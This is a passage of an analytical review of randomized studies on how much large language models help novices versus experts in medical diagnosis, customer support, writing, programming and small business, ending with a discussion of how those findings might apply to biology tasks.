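Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 medical students in Germany to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use their usual resources, and nearly everyone used Google. Students with AI got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it.

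These students entered a prepared prompt and the complete case, and entered them again if they had left anything out, so they didn't have to work out what to tell the model. They also knew more medicine than the general public, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference from the British trial. And the AI group answered every case once before seeing GPT-4o's suggestions, which gave them a second attempt and more time.

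The effect of AI varied greatly between cases. No student in the control group identified a rare disease of the blood vessels, while 85% of those with AI did. On a case of rheumatoid arthritis, however, the model usually suggested a childhood form of the disease, although the patient was 20. The share of the AI group with the right answer fell from 73.5% before they consulted the model to 52.9% afterwards. More confident students were more often right when they worked without AI, but confidence no longer predicted accuracy once they had used it.

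### Physicians with AI and conventional resources

The gains for physicians range from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half also had GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −4 to 8 points, which, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

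Later trials mostly found larger gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), much of the same team tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, or 3.7 points higher after the researchers adjusted for answer length. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked either with traditional resources or with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. The clinicians with AI scored 7 to 10 points higher.

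The largest gain came from a trial in Pakistan. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* that physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. According to the trial's registry entry, the control group could use PubMed and Google, but not Google's AI Overviews. Both groups had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes, so the trial can't show how much of the gain depended on that training.

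More recent tools don't always help. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a European-certified medical model saved time but didn't improve accuracy.

None of these results compares novices with experts, but they suggest a useful way to think about the comparison. Let *M* be the model's score when it works alone, *P* a person's score without AI, and *c* the share of the model's lead that the person manages to capture:

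uplift = *c* × (*M* − *P*)

Here are the shares for the trials that also tested the model alone:

| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Model alone | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American physicians, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Clinicians, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| American physicians, treatment decisions | 36% | 43% | 44% | 91% |
| Physicians in Pakistan, diagnosis | 43% | 71% | About 83% | 71% |
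| German medical students, diagnosis | 32% | 78% | 72% | 115% |

The shares are rough estimates, especially for treatment decisions, where the model's lead was small and uncertain. The students' share was above 100% because some of them rejected the model's mistakes. In the British trial, the share for naming conditions was negative.

Novices have more to gain because their *P* is lower, but they may capture a smaller share. Suppose that a model scores 90, novices score 30 and experts score 70. If both groups capture half of the model's lead, novices gain 30 points and experts 10. Experts gain more only if they capture more than three times the share that novices do, for example 50% against 10%. A prepared prompt could therefore reverse the interaction effect by helping novices capture more. (The equation stops being useful when experts already score above the model, since any gain must then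 come from combining the model's knowledge with their own.)

### Gains by level of medical training

In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised scores by 3 points among residents, who have medical degrees but are still training in a specialty, and by 0.5 points among attendings, who are fully trained. The researchers recorded participants' training beforehand but don't report testing whether the two groups' gains differed. The published interval for attendings, −9 to 1, is probably a misprint for −9 to 10, since it should be centred on 0.5. If so, the interval for the residents' extra gain of 2.5 points runs from about −10 to 15, which is too wide to show which group benefited more.

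The results for experience with AI are similar. Physicians who used language models more than monthly gained 5 points from GPT-4, while the others lost 0.5. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −8 to 19 points. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with less AI experience seemed to gain more, but neither result is precise enough for the disagreement to mean much.

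A trial in China points more clearly towards larger gains for weaker performers. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 186 doctors on childhood asthma before telling them which group they were in. The doctors then answered the same questions with a national guideline and either ChatGPT or ordinary internet search. The ChatGPT group averaged 72 out of 100 on the second test and the search group 50.

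Among doctors in eastern China, those from smaller hospitals had the lowest scores on the first test and improved most with ChatGPT, while those from the region's top hospitals scored highest and improved least. The doctors from smaller hospitals were also the only group that improved with internet search, so some of their larger improvement with ChatGPT came from having any resources at all. ChatGPT's advantage over search therefore differed less between hospitals than the improvement with ChatGPT did. The researchers don't describe an interaction test of whether that advantage differed by hospital.

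*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* does test the interaction. In this 2026 study, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then did so again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| Senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 24.7 | 3.5 |

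Both intermediate and senior physicians gained a lot from AI, and intermediate physicians with AI did better than senior physicians without it. Intermediate physicians gained slightly more in percentage points, but senior physicians had the larger odds ratio (calculated from the averages). The interaction between seniority and AI use was not significant.

Two similar studies also found that less experienced doctors caught up. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, radiologists in training included the right diagnosis among their top three 62.5% of the time alone and 81.1% with AI. Fully qualified radiologists scored 80.7% without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compared 28 physicians at four levels of experience. It concluded that AI eliminated the differences between levels, because they were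 statistically significant before the physicians saw the AI's suggestions and not afterwards. But with seven physicians at each level, a comparison of two levels has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so quite large differences could have remained undetected.

The orthopaedic, radiology and haematology results all compare the same doctors before and after they saw AI suggestions. This makes them weaker evidence of AI's advantage over internet search, because a second look at a case can help on its own and no control group spent the extra time searching.

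### Skill with AI and skill with search

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised study that tested several moderators at once. The study recruited 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least nine hours over three days learning how language models work. The ChatGPT group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the control group could use anything except language models, including textbooks, YouTube, online articles and other people. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the final exam. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the control group 48%.

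The students had taken a knowledge test before randomisation. Neither their scores on it nor their university grades significantly affected the gain (p = 0.2 and p = 0.59), but their skill at writing prompts and checking the AI's answers did. More skilled students gained more, and novices gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill.

This study provides some of the most direct evidence that novices' gains depend on how well they use AI, but it has a serious weakness in that it is unclear how this skill was measured. The paper lists skill with AI among the things students rated in a survey before the study, but later says it was inferred from their behaviour and not self-rated. If the researchers judged it from how students used ChatGPT during the study, it is a post-treatment variable. In addition, 20 people left the control group and 9 left the ChatGPT group, so the two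 groups may no longer have been comparable by the final exam. The exam also measured what people had learned, while most uplift studies measure what they can do while using the model.

There is even less evidence about search skill. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people with a lot of experience searching for data considered a language model less efficient for this than inexperienced people did. This fits the idea that AI mainly replaces search skill, but the result is based on opinions about efficiency rather than measured performance. Experienced searchers may dislike giving up a method they know well.

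### Customer support, writing and software

In workplace studies, weaker or newer workers usually gain more from AI. The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The researchers also compared gains by how well agents had performed before they got it. The least skilled agents gained most, while the best became only slightly faster and their work quality fell a little. The company introduced the assistant in stages and not at random, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's.

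Some of the benefit remained when the tool was unavailable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

Writing shows a similar pattern. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), Noy and Zhang found in a 2023 experiment that people with a chatbot finished professional writing tasks about 40% faster. The less skilled gained most, and their work became about as good as that of more skilled people. In programming, Cui and colleagues found in three field experiments at large firms, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers completed, and that less experienced developers gained most. However, the number of tasks completed is a poor measure of quality, where experienced developers might have the advantage.

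Very experienced developers may not gain from AI at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR thought the developers' familiarity with the code was one likely reason. The trial included no novices for comparison.

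METR's 2026 follow-up had selection problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thought newer tools probably did speed developers up, but considered its data unreliable. Biology trials could face the same problem as AI use spreads. If experts and novices differed in their willingness to join an internet-only arm, this would distort comparisons between the two groups.

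*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies of AI coding assistants and finds an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Gains tended to be larger in controlled experiments than in companies and open-source projects. Comparing novices in a laboratory study with professionals in a workplace study can therefore be misleading, since the setting alone could produce a difference in gains.

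Stronger performers sometimes gain more. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave Kenyan small-business owners either a business guide or an adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average, because it helped owners whose businesses were doing well before the study and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems.

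### Which tasks favour novices and which favour experts

No meta-analysis seems to compare gains from AI by skill level across different kinds of work. *AI and jobs* comes closest. It concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

Differences between the tasks may explain these results. A customer support agent didn't have to think of a question, because the assistant read the chat and suggested a reply. The German students had a prompt ready to use. In both cases the model received most of the information it needed and the user could adopt its answer with few changes, so a weak performer could close much of the gap with the model. The Kenyan owners, by contrast, had to decide which problem to raise, judge whether general advice suited their shop, and carry it out.

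AI's advantage also depends on whether the model is good at the task. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely than those without it to solve a problem beyond the model's abilities. People who can recognise such problems lose less, but recognising them usually takes expertise.

How people use AI can also matter. *AI and jobs* describes a writing experiment in which skilled writers produced worse work when AI did much of the writing, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft. When AI only gave feedback, less skilled writers improved and skilled writers did no worse. A study that tells everyone to use AI in the same way could therefore underestimate how much one group would benefit if people chose for themselves how to use it.

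### How far the results apply to biology

The workplace results are a poor guide to biology. Even a new support agent knows what a customer's problem looks like and finds out quickly if a reply hasn't helped. The gap between a new agent and a good one is also much smaller than the gap between someone who has never studied biology and a virologist. And these studies compared AI users with people doing their jobs as usual, not with people who had time to search the web for an answer.

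Medicine is a better guide to biology because its tasks are technical and wrong answers can sound convincing. Someone could easily make a mistake in biology like the one the German students made about rheumatoid arthritis. But most of the medical trials tested people with at least some medical training, so their results apply more to moderately trained biologists than to complete beginners. The British trial tested the general public, but on common illnesses that many people already know something about.

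Written biology questions resemble the German trial because a novice can paste the whole question into a model. Large gains for novices on such questions, like those Zhang, Knight and colleagues found, are therefore believable, and novices could well gain more than experts when the model is much better than both groups. Expertise is more likely to increase the benefit on long, open-ended planning tasks, which are more like running a business in Kenya.

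Laboratory work has more in common with the British trial. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice what has changed, decide which details matter and put them into words, much as a patient has to describe symptoms. The beginner may leave out details the model needs to give the right answer. None of the medical or office studies tested work done by hand, so they can't show how much these omissions reduce novices' gains in the laboratory. Researchers could test this by giving some beginners and some trained biologists a checklist of what to report to the model when something goes wrong, then seeing whether the checklist increases the beginners' uplift more.
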